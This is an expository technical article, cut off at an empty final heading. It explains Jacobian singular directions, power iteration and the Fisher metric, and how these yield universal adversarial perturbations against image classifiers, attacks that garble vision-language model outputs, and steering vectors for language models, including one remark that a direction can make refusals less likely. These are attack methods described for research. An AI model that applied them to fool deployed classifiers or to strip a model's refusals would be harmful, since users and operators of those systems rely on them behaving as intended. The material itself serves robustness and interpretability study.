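# Jacobian singular directions as tools for steering and attacking neural networks

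## What a Jacobian's singular directions are and how they are found

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as pixel values into scores for kinds of object, or numbers representing a piece of text into scores for the next word. The function as a whole is far from linear, but near any particular input, a small change to the input changes the output by approximately that change multiplied by a matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, ranks directions of input change by how far each moves the output.

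The directions at the top of that ranking interest several groups. Attackers look for the smallest change to a photograph that makes a classifier mislabel it. Meteorologists want to know which small errors in today's measurements will grow fastest. Language model researchers look for small changes to a model's internal activations that alter what it writes.

### Layers, activations and steering vectors

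A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector, transforms it with weights fixed by training, and passes on the result. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called its activation.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer the vector holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. The model multiplies this final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each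 one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour without retraining it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built such vectors from a single pair of prompts, one about love and one about hate, say, by subtracting the activations of one from those of the other at a chosen layer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), uses the mean difference over a set of contrasting examples and adds it to the residual stream. In the notation of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector is

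v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where h(x) is the residual stream at one layer and token position, each xᵢ⁺ is an example that shows the behaviour, and each xᵢ⁻ is its opposite. At run time h becomes h + αv, and the number α sets the strength.

CAA works on average, but its effect varies between prompts, and on some it has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied why, using 36 sets of binary-choice questions, and found that steering was more reliable on sets where the individual differences h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) pointed in similar directions.

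Singular directions are computed from the network's own derivatives at an input, so unlike CAA, they do not require examples of the behaviour. However, nothing in their construction ties them to any behaviour that a person would recognise.

### The Jacobian and its singular value decomposition

Let f be a network, or the part of one that lies between a source layer, where the push goes in, and a target layer, where one observes its effect. Let x be an input to f and d a small change to it. The Jacobian J at x is the matrix for which

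f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d,

with an error that shrinks faster than d itself. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For networks made of simple on-off units the approximation can even be exact: Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that it holds with equality as long as x + d leaves the same units switched on. In smooth networks the error grows roughly with the square of the length of d.

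The singular value decomposition writes J as U Σ Vᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. These satisfy J vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ, so J maps a unit step along vᵢ to a step of length σᵢ along uᵢ.

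It follows that v₁, the top singular direction, solves the problem "maximise the length of Jv over all unit vectors v". Any unit v is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … whose squared coefficients sum to 1. Multiplying by J gives c₁σ₁u₁ + c₂σ₂u₂ + …, and because the uᵢ are perpendicular, the squared length of the result is

‖Jv‖² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It cannot exceed σ₁², and it reaches σ₁² when all the weight is on v₁. The vector v₂ maximizes the average among directions perpendicular to v₁, and each later vector does the same among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

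The formula also explains why random pushes tend to do so little. A random direction spreads its weight evenly across the singular directions on average, so its expected squared stretch is the mean of the squared singular values. In a trained network, that mean can be far below the largest squared value, because a few singular values can be much larger than thousands of others. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The product's effective rank, roughly how many directions carry most of the squared stretch, was 6.7.

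### Why eigenvalues miss amplification

Eigenvalues don't always measure how much a matrix can amplify an input. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps onto itself, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix J with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue, and its eigenvectors all lie along (1, 0), which J leaves unchanged. But J maps (0, 1) to (10, 1), which is about ten times as long.

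The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which here has rows (1, 10) and (10, 101). Its eigenvalues are about 101.99 and 0.0098, so the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099. The top singular direction is about (0.099, 0.995), and J maps it to about (10.05, 0.995), a vector about ten times as long. The input lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, while the output lies almost entirely along the first. No eigenvector can change direction like this, because J maps each eigenvector to a multiple of itself.

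Matrices of this kind, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal. For a normal matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so the problem does not arise. The problem can occur even without a repeated eigenvalue like the one in the example. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette, 2026) analyzes a system that evolves in time under the matrix with rows (−1, α) and (0, −2). Its eigenvalues, −1 and −2, are distinct, and both correspond to decay. Yet if the system starts at (0, 1), its first coordinate rises from zero to a peak of α/4 before it decays, and α can be arbitrarily large.

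In the classic case, from fluid dynamics, eigenvalue analysis predicts that flow between two flat plates first becomes unstable at a Reynolds number (a measure of speed against viscosity) of 5,772, but in the laboratory turbulence sets in at about 1,000. Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993) calculated in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* that small disturbances to such flows can grow by factors on the order of 100,000 even though every eigenmode decays.

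Trained transformers are also non-normal, especially near the input. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading input directions of each layer's Jacobian with its 64 leading output directions, on a scale where a symmetric matrix scores 1 and chance overlap scores 0.016. The early layers of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.04 and the late ones about 0.55. So in an early layer, the input direction that produces the largest response is almost unrelated to the direction of that response, much as in the 2-by-2 example. When the input and output differ in size, as in a classifier that maps 150,000 pixel values to 1,000 scores, J is not square and has no eigenvalues.

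### Power iteration

A Jacobian between two residual-stream vectors of Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 17 million entries, and computing it column by column takes 4,096 separate calculations for each input. Power iteration finds the top singular direction using only two operations, without writing out the matrix.

A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, is the rate at which the output moves as the input moves along v. Software can compute it by automatic differentiation, or simply run the network on x + εv and x − εv for a small ε and divide the difference between the outputs by 2ε. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀw, runs the other way, from output to input. It is ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass that every training program already performs. The algorithm alternates the two:

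1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute w = Jv with a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Compute z = Jᵀw with a vector-Jacobian product, so that z = JᵀJv.
4. Replace v with z divided by its length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until v settles. The length of Jv is then the estimate of σ₁.

This works because the starting vector is a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and each round multiplies the coefficient of vᵢ by σᵢ². After n rounds, the ratio of v₂'s coefficient to v₁'s has been multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)²ⁿ, and the ratios for the lower directions have shrunk even faster. In the 2-by-2 example, one round is nearly enough, even though the start (1, 0) is almost perpendicular to v₁. Step 2 gives (1, 0) and step 3 gives (1, 10), which scales to (0.0995, 0.9950). The true v₁ is (0.0985, 0.9951).

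The top two singular values are closer together in real networks. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports first and second singular values of 615.3 and 386.9 for Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "The capital of France is". The squared ratio is about 0.40, so five rounds cut the unwanted share of v₂ roughly a hundredfold. If σ₂/σ₁ were 0.95, the same five rounds would leave about 60 per cent of it. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, there is no single top direction. A small gap between them also makes the top direction less stable from one input to the next.

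Power iteration needs fewer rounds when it starts from a good guess. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator that refines a picture over many steps. The paper uses five rounds at the first step it steers and two at each later step, because each later search starts from the direction found at the previous step.

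To find several directions at once, one replaces the single vector with a block of k perpendicular unit vectors and applies JᵀJ to each. The algorithm makes the vectors perpendicular again after every round because they would otherwise all converge towards v₁. The block converges to the space that v₁ to vₖ span, but its individual columns may still be mixtures of these directions. To separate them, the algorithm multiplies J by the block, computes the singular value decomposition of the resulting narrow matrix, which requires little computation, and uses its right singular vectors to rotate the block's columns.

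This procedure is also called subspace iteration, and *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes it as raising the singular values to a power, which widens the gap between the large ones and the rest. *Subspace Iteration Randomization and Singular Value Problems* (2014) shows that with a block of ℓ columns, where ℓ is at least k, convergence depends on the ratio σₗ₊₁/σₖ, so a few extra columns can speed it up when σₖ is in a cluster of nearly equal values. According to *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), older practice favoured blocks of three or four columns, while newer work runs large blocks for few rounds. The same survey recommends block Krylov methods when greater accuracy is needed, though they require more storage and more complicated code. The procedure takes little compute for language models, roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers according to Ayyub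 and Strand in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*.

Whatever the method, the sign of each vector is arbitrary. If v₁ and u₁ satisfy J v₁ = σ₁u₁, so do −v₁ and −u₁, and which pair the method returns depends on the random start. The sign matters for steering because, to first order, v₁ and −v₁ push the output in opposite directions. If one makes a refusal more likely, the other makes it less likely, so testing only one sign shows only one of the two effects. Averaging vectors over several runs also needs care, because v₁ and −v₁ cancel.

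### What counts as a large change

So far "large" has meant Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Other measures of size can give different directions. Suppose the squared size of an output change Δ is ΔᵀMΔ, for some symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues. To first order Δ = Jd, so the squared size of the effect of d is dᵀ(JᵀMJ)d. The matrix JᵀMJ is the sensitivity matrix, and its top eigenvector is the most sensitive direction under the metric M. When M is the identity, the sensitivity matrix is JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J and whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Power iteration still works if we multiply by M between steps 2 and 3.

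For language models a natural alternative is the change in the predicted probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for an old distribution p and a new one q is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term, and for small changes a quadratic form describes it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that

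KL ≈ ½ dᵀ(JᵀHJ)d,

where J runs from the chosen layer to the final residual stream and H is the Fisher information of the softmax. In concrete terms, H is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix when one draws tokens with the probabilities that the model currently assigns to them. If one takes the logits themselves as the output, H becomes diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The Euclidean and Fisher metrics can give orthogonal top singular directions. For example, in a model with two tokens and equal logits, let the Jacobian J from a two-dimensional activation to the logits have rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). A unit step along (1, 0) raises both logits by 3, a Euclidean change of about 4.2. A unit step along (0, 1) raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, a change of about 1.4. The top direction under the Euclidean metric is therefore (1, 0). But adding the same constant to every logit leaves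 the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the step along (1, 0) has no effect on them, and the top direction under the Fisher metric is (0, 1).

In a real model, the probabilities change far more along some directions than others. Wang and colleagues computed JᵀHJ exactly for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 dimensions. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, and its effective rank was between 2 and 17 per cent of the full dimension, depending on the layer. So a steering vector of fixed length can disrupt the model's predictions severely or hardly at all, depending on its direction.

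The result also depends on how the size of the input change is measured. Attacks on image classifiers often limit how much any single pixel may change, but not the total length of the change. Roth and colleagues show that the same forward and backward passes still apply. Under such a limit, step 4 keeps only the sign of each entry of z, so the resulting pattern changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down.

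Whatever the metric, J is specific to the input where it is computed. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the Jacobian at (3, 0) is the row (0, 3), the top direction is (0, 1), and a push of 0.1 along it raises the output by 0.3. At (−3, 0) the top direction is again (0, 1), but the same push lowers the output by 0.3. At (0, 3) the top direction is (1, 0), and a push along (0, 1) leaves the output unchanged.

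By definition, a top singular direction of the Jacobian J has a large effect, but only at the input where J was computed and for a push d small enough that Jd describes the resulting change. Steering also requires the effect to be predictable, so that whoever adds the direction knows which behaviour will change and which way, usually for pushes that are not small. A single fixed perturbation that fools a classifier on most images must have something close to the same effect on every input. Only experiments can show whether singular directions have these further properties.

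## One perturbation for most images, built from hidden-layer Jacobians

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that, when added to all images, can make a classifier err on most of them. Its fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class it changes. *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method for finding one, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which works through training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, the method finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds this change to the pattern, and scales the total back to the permitted size. The method needs roughly 3,000 images to reach a fooling rate of about 60 per cent.

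In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) reached the same rate with 64 images by computing a kind of top singular direction.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the pattern v that moves a hidden layer's activation furthest, whereas many attacks lower the classifier's score for the correct class. If J(x) is the Jacobian from the pixels of image x to that layer, they choose v to make J(x)v as large as possible. This requires no labels, but it assumes that a large disturbance in the hidden layer will carry through to the predicted class. The calculation doesn't rule out that later layers will damp the disturbance.

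P-norms measure the sizes of the pattern and the disturbance. The p-norm of a vector v is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). At p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entries count for more, until at p = ∞ the norm is the largest absolute entry. The (p,q)-singular vector of J is the v that maximises ‖Jv‖_q among vectors with ‖v‖_p = 1. When p = q = 2, it is the ordinary top singular direction.

For images they set p = ∞, which limits how far any one pixel value may move. A Euclidean limit would allow the whole change to be concentrated in a few conspicuous pixels. For example, if J is the single row (3, 1), the best v of Euclidean length 1 is about (0.95, 0.32), while the best v with no entry above 1 in absolute value is (1, 1), where both entries are at the limit. For the response they set q = 10, as a smooth substitute for q = ∞, which would count only the most disturbed unit in the layer.

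A universal pattern has to work on many images, and each image has its own Jacobian. The objective is therefore a sum over a batch:

maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1.

This is the same as stacking all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding its (p,q)-singular vector. The sum adds the sizes of the responses, so responses in opposite directions do not cancel, whereas averaging the Jacobians first would let them cancel. For example, if two images have Jacobians (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and p = q = 2, the best direction is (1, 0), which changes the two activations by 3 and −3. The average Jacobian is (0, 1), which gives that direction no weight.

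However, the sum can be large even if the response is large on only some images. With q = 10, doubling the response on an image multiplies its contribution to the sum by 1,024.

### The generalised power method

For one early layer of the classifier VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid forming it by adapting power iteration to other norms, following a method that Boyd published in 1974. With p = ∞, each round differs from ordinary power iteration in two places:

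1. After computing the response J(xⱼ)v for each image, the method replaces each entry w of the responses with sign(w)|w|^(q−1). With q = 2 this changes nothing. With q = 10 it raises every entry to the ninth power, so the most disturbed units dominate.
2. After multiplying each result by J(xⱼ)ᵀ and adding up over the batch to get z, the method replaces v with the sign of each entry of z, instead of scaling z to length 1.

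Once v settles, they multiply it by the number of brightness levels by which each pixel value may change.

The vector z is the gradient of the objective, up to a constant. Among patterns with entries between −1 and 1, the signs of z give the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. Because the objective is convex, no round can lower it, but the method can stop at a pattern that is not the best. Kamath and colleagues note that finding the maximum is NP-hard for most choices of p and q, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

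If the procedure uses only one image and replaces the hidden layer with the classifier's loss, it stops after one round at the sign of the loss gradient. This is the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on single images.

### Results by layer and network

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested three convolutional classifiers from the mid-2010s, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every pattern came from the same 64 images and changed each pixel value by ten levels out of 255. They report these singular values and fooling rates:

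| Network | Layer | Largest singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 60 | 44% |
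| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19 | 35% |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 139 | 34% |
| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 16 | 34% |

On VGG-19, lowering q from 10 to 5 raised the best rate to about 63 per cent. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) found that random noise within the same limit changed 8 to 12 per cent of predictions on similar networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 56 per cent with only 16 images, and they estimate that 32 images and 30 rounds would take about a minute on one graphics card and give about 60 per cent. On the same hardware, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran for ten minutes with 128 images and reached about 20 per cent.

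Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest using the largest singular value to measure a network's robustness, but their results give this little support. In both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table has the highest fooling rate, and in ResNet50 the layer with the largest value ties for the lowest. They acknowledge that a larger value does not mean a higher fooling rate when comparing layers, but argue that networks with larger values are easier to fool overall, with VGG-19 first and ResNet50 last. ResNet50 does have far smaller values, but VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 in all four layers of the table, even though VGG-19 is easier to fool. One likely reason is that singular values at different layers have no common scale. If one layer's activations are usually ten times as large as another's, a disturbance there may also need to be ten times as large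 to matter to later layers.

The patterns also transfer between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60 per cent of images and ResNet50 on 47 per cent, more than the patterns computed on those two networks themselves did. Many of the patterns look like dense textures of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that edge-like noise disrupts all such networks because they all detect edges in their early layers.

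### Why so few images are enough

Khrulkov and Oseledets hypothesised, but did not prove, that a small batch of images could stand in for the whole dataset. Kamath and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simpler construction. They run any existing attack on each of a few images and record the direction it moves each one. They scale these directions to length 1, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and use the matrix's top right singular vector as the universal perturbation. The method does not use the network's hidden layers and needs only an ordinary singular value decomposition.

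Their first theorem gives conditions under which such a vector should work. Let v be the unit vector that aligns best with the attack directions over all images, and let λ be the average squared cosine of the angle between v and those directions. Assume that an image changes class once it has moved far enough along its own attack direction. Then for any δ below √λ, a push along v that is 1/δ times as long as the longest single-image perturbation should lose at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²) of the original attack's fooling rate. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 13 percentage points at twice the length. With λ = 0.3 and the same δ, the loss could be 93 points, so the guarantee is very weak.

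The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that either v or −v works for most images, while a universal perturbation must use the same sign for every image. If half of the attack directions equal v and the other half equal −v, then λ is 1, yet each sign is guaranteed to work on only half of the images. In general, the proof guarantees only half of the theorem's rate for the better sign. The hidden-layer objective doesn't depend on the sign in the same way, because v and −v disturb the layer equally to first order.

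The second theorem estimates how many images are needed, using matrix concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average of random matrices strays from its expected value. Here the matrices are uuᵀ, where u is one attack direction, and about (1/λ)(log d)/ε² images bring their average to within a relative error of ε. This number grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of pixel values. The Davis–Kahan theorem then bounds the error in the average's top eigenvector. That error is of order ε/γ, where γ is the gap between the first and second eigenvalues as a fraction of the first. If the gap is small, the estimated direction can be far off even when the estimated matrix is nearly right.

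In the experiments, patterns from 64 images did as well as patterns from 1,024, but the patterns were weak. On VGG-19, the best pattern fooled 13 per cent of images when its length was 4 per cent of the average image's length, and 38 per cent when it was 14 per cent. Kamath and colleagues treat the smaller size as comparable to the limit of ten levels and concede that the hidden-layer attack is stronger. That attack also benefited from a search for the best layer and q.

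The same construction has since worked outside vision. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied it to transformers that recover transmitted messages from noisy signals. They computed the loss gradient at many received signals and took the top eigenvector of the average of the gradients' outer products. For one code, one of the decoders got one message in 2,200 wrong without an attack. Random noise at a thousandth of the signal's energy raised the error rate to one in 1,700, and a fixed shift of the same size along the eigenvector raised it to one in 150. An iterative universal attack raised it to only one in 360.

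### Fourier waves in convolutional networks

These theorems show how to find a shared direction if one exists. Tsuzuku and Sato traced one source of shared directions to convolution.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the image is a regular wave of light and dark stripes, the output is a wave with the same spacing and orientation, though its strength and position may change. These waves are the Fourier basis functions, and every image is a sum of them. Tsuzuku and Sato consider a stack of convolutional layers with no activation functions, in which the image's edges wrap around. They prove that each right singular vector of the stack can be a single wave, with some weighting of the colour channels. Skip connections and normalisation layers do not change this, but a layer that reduces the image's resolution mixes a few related frequencies.

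Such a network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every image and its top direction is universal. In a real network, the activation functions make the Jacobian vary from image to image, so the proof no longer applies. Experiments are then needed to determine whether the waves remain sensitive directions.

Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to a batch of images and recorded the fooling rate at each frequency. They then chose one wave to use on four ImageNet classifiers. It changed between 35 and 50 per cent of their predictions at a size of ten levels, and between 62 and 76 per cent at twenty. The best ready-made patterns from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one chosen for each network, changed between 46 and 65 per cent at ten levels. Changing single pixels, even by the full range of brightness, had almost no effect.

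A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first hidden layer and uses no sliding filter. After training on the same images, it showed no sensitive frequencies in most cases, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from convolution rather than from the photographs. The patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are also strongest at the low and middle frequencies to which the convolutional networks are most sensitive.

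Convolutional architecture makes waves likely candidates for universal directions, but the training data also determine whether any of them fools the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best wave fooled three of the four convolutional networks on less than 1 per cent of images.

### Sparse patterns and newer classifiers

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) changed the method to alter only a few pixels, but each as much as possible. Its truncated power iteration follows the same procedure, except that it sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero before taking the signs. The value of k starts high and falls gradually to its target, because the procedure converges less reliably if it discards most pixels at once.

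They computed each pattern from 256 ImageNet images, changed 5 per cent of the pixels, and searched for the best layer and the best q on another 5,000 images. They also retested the 2017 dense attack on the same nine classifiers, using a similar search. The last two classifiers in this table, DeiT and ViT, are transformers.

| Classifier | Dense attack, ten levels | Sparse attack, 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
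| DenseNet161 | 34% | 89% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 34% | 37% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13% | 15% |
| InceptionV3 | 28% | 85% |
| ResNet101 | 50% | 95% |
| ResNet152 | 36% | 95% |
| WideResNet101 | 36% | 94% |
| DeiT base | 31% | 43% |
| ViT base | 26% | 53% |

Under the dense attack, none of the nine reached VGG-19's fooling rate of 60 per cent, and the average was about 32 per cent. The sparse attack averaged 67 per cent, but its perturbations were larger. On a 224-by-224 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a dense perturbation of ten levels has a Euclidean length of about 15, while a sparse one that moves 2,509 values by the full range has a length of about 50. When Kuvshinova and colleagues reduced the number of changed pixels until the two attacks fooled ResNet152 equally often, 0.27 per cent of pixels remained. The sparse perturbation's length was then close to the dense one's, between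 about 12 and 20 depending on how many colour channels change in each pixel. Much of the sparse attack's advantage in the table may therefore come from its larger perturbations. Their 2025 journal version likewise reports that changing less than 1 per cent of pixels matches dense attacks.

The best q was 1 for every classifier, whereas 5 had worked best in the 2017 experiments on VGG-19. With q = 1, an image that responds twice as strongly counts only twice as much, so a few images are less likely to dominate the sum, which may help a pattern meant for all of them. ViT cuts each image into square patches before processing it. Its pattern formed a near-regular grid along the joins between patches, so here too the shared direction seems to reflect how the network processes an image.

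Sparse patterns transferred much better than dense ones between most architectures. The sparse pattern computed on ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98 per cent of images, against 28 per cent for the dense one. The pattern from InceptionV3 fooled ViT on 58 per cent, more than ViT's own pattern did. No transferred pattern fooled EfficientNetB3 on more than 15 per cent.

A fooling rate counts every change of label, including changes from a wrong answer to another wrong answer or to the right one. The sparse attack had a fooling rate of 37 per cent on EfficientNetB0, but it caused errors on 30 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong class results. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, use several singular vectors to build attacks that aim for chosen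 classes, but they build them separately for each image. The sparse attack's bright isolated pixels are also easy to smooth away. A 3-by-3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, cut the fooling rate on EfficientNetB0 from 37 to 17 per cent, but no filter size brought the rate on DenseNet161 below 79 per cent.

### Weight matrices and vision-language models

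Computing a hidden-layer Jacobian requires the network's weights and at least a few images. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use only the weights. They compute the top right singular vector of each linear layer's weight matrix, then adjust a single pattern until the disturbance reaching each layer aligns with that layer's vector. At ten levels, the pattern fooled VGG-19 on 92 per cent of images, GoogLeNet on 60 per cent and ResNet152 on 65 per cent. When the method used only the first half of the network, the rate fell by four points on AlexNet, an older classifier, but from 93 to 67 per cent on VGG-16. All of these networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the results are little evidence about current models.

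Universal perturbations still work on recent systems. *LAMP* (2026) attacks multimodal language models that take several images at once and reports success rates of about 70 per cent against two defences. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns one image pattern and a word substitution on a model the attacker controls, then uses them on models the attacker cannot inspect. Both methods train their perturbations by optimisation, so they do not show whether a singular vector from a few dozen images would be enough to attack these systems.

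In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, three open models that describe images in words. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 100 images, limited to about one brightness level. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering a layer's input towards the bottom singular vectors of its weight matrix garbled the descriptions far more than steering it towards the top ones, which seems at first to favour the opposite end of the spectrum.

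This does not contradict the earlier results, because the two attacks work differently. Khrulkov and Oseledets choose an added pattern that the network amplifies into a strong disturbance. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues move the whole activation, including the part that carries the image's content, into directions that the next matrix nearly erases, so the model loses information it needs. By one measure of overlap with the original description, this second attack lowered scores by 31 to 98 per cent more than the best competing attack on Qwen2.5-VL, but by at most 3 per cent more on Gemma 3.

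## How closely single-image attacks follow the top singular direction

A single-image attack computes a perturbation to fool a classifier on one particular image. It usually follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, without computing any singular vectors. In 2019 Roth and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such an attack is power iteration on the Jacobian, and that training a network to resist it penalises the Jacobian's largest singular value. They also measured how closely ordinary attacks, which do not meet those conditions, align with the top singular direction.

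### Iterated gradient attacks and adversarial training

Where FGSM takes a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterated attack, takes several smaller ones. With a limit ε on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within distance ε of the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
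3. Move a distance α along the gradient.
4. If the new point is further than ε from x, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images while the network learns and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Roth and colleagues analyse a version that minimises the loss on clean images plus λ times the highest attack loss within distance ε of each image.

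### When the attack is power iteration

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 2 is Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian from pixels to logits and u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. So each round of the attack computes a vector-Jacobian product, which is half of a round of power iteration.

The other half appears if the attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible from their clean values. The loss is ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖, where x* is the perturbed image, and u points along f(x*) − f(x). If the current perturbation is εv and the network is linear within the limit, this difference equals εJv, so the pixel gradient points along JᵀJv. With a very large α, the previous position no longer matters, and step 4 scales the result back to length ε. The attack has therefore replaced v with JᵀJv at a fixed length, as power iteration does.

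Once the attack converges, the perturbation is εv₁ and it moves the logits by εσ₁. Adversarial training then minimises the clean loss plus λεσ₁ on each training image. Roth and colleagues prove the same correspondence for other ways of measuring the input and output changes, with the (p,q)-singular vectors from the previous section replacing v₁.

The theorem assumes that no unit switches on or off anywhere within the perturbation limit, that the step size α tends to infinity, and that the attacker uses the logit-distance loss. The assumption about α seems harmless, because when Roth and colleagues trained networks with increasing step sizes, robustness rose at first and then stayed level even for very large steps.

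The theorem also equates two procedures, and either can miss the true maximum when the norms are not both Euclidean. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, using a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 2 and 1. They limit the Euclidean length of the input and measure the output by its largest entry. About 30% of random starts lead the method to settle on the second coordinate and return 1 instead of the correct answer, 2.

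The choice of loss matters more. Most attacks use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For this loss, u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, and it does not depend on Jv. In the earlier two-class example, the logits are equal and J has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The logit-distance attack converges to the top singular direction, (1, 0), which raises both logits equally and so cannot change the prediction. If the first class is correct, u is (−0.5, 0.5) and the cross-entropy gradient is (0, −1), which is perpendicular to the top singular direction.

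In general, the gradient is the sum of σᵢ(uᵢ·u)vᵢ over all singular directions. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. The gradient lies close to v₁ only if σ₁ times the overlap between u and u₁ outweighs the other terms. A large σ₁ makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. In a nearly linear network, further rounds of a cross-entropy attack do little to bring the perturbation closer to v₁, because u changes only as the probabilities change.

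### Measured alignment

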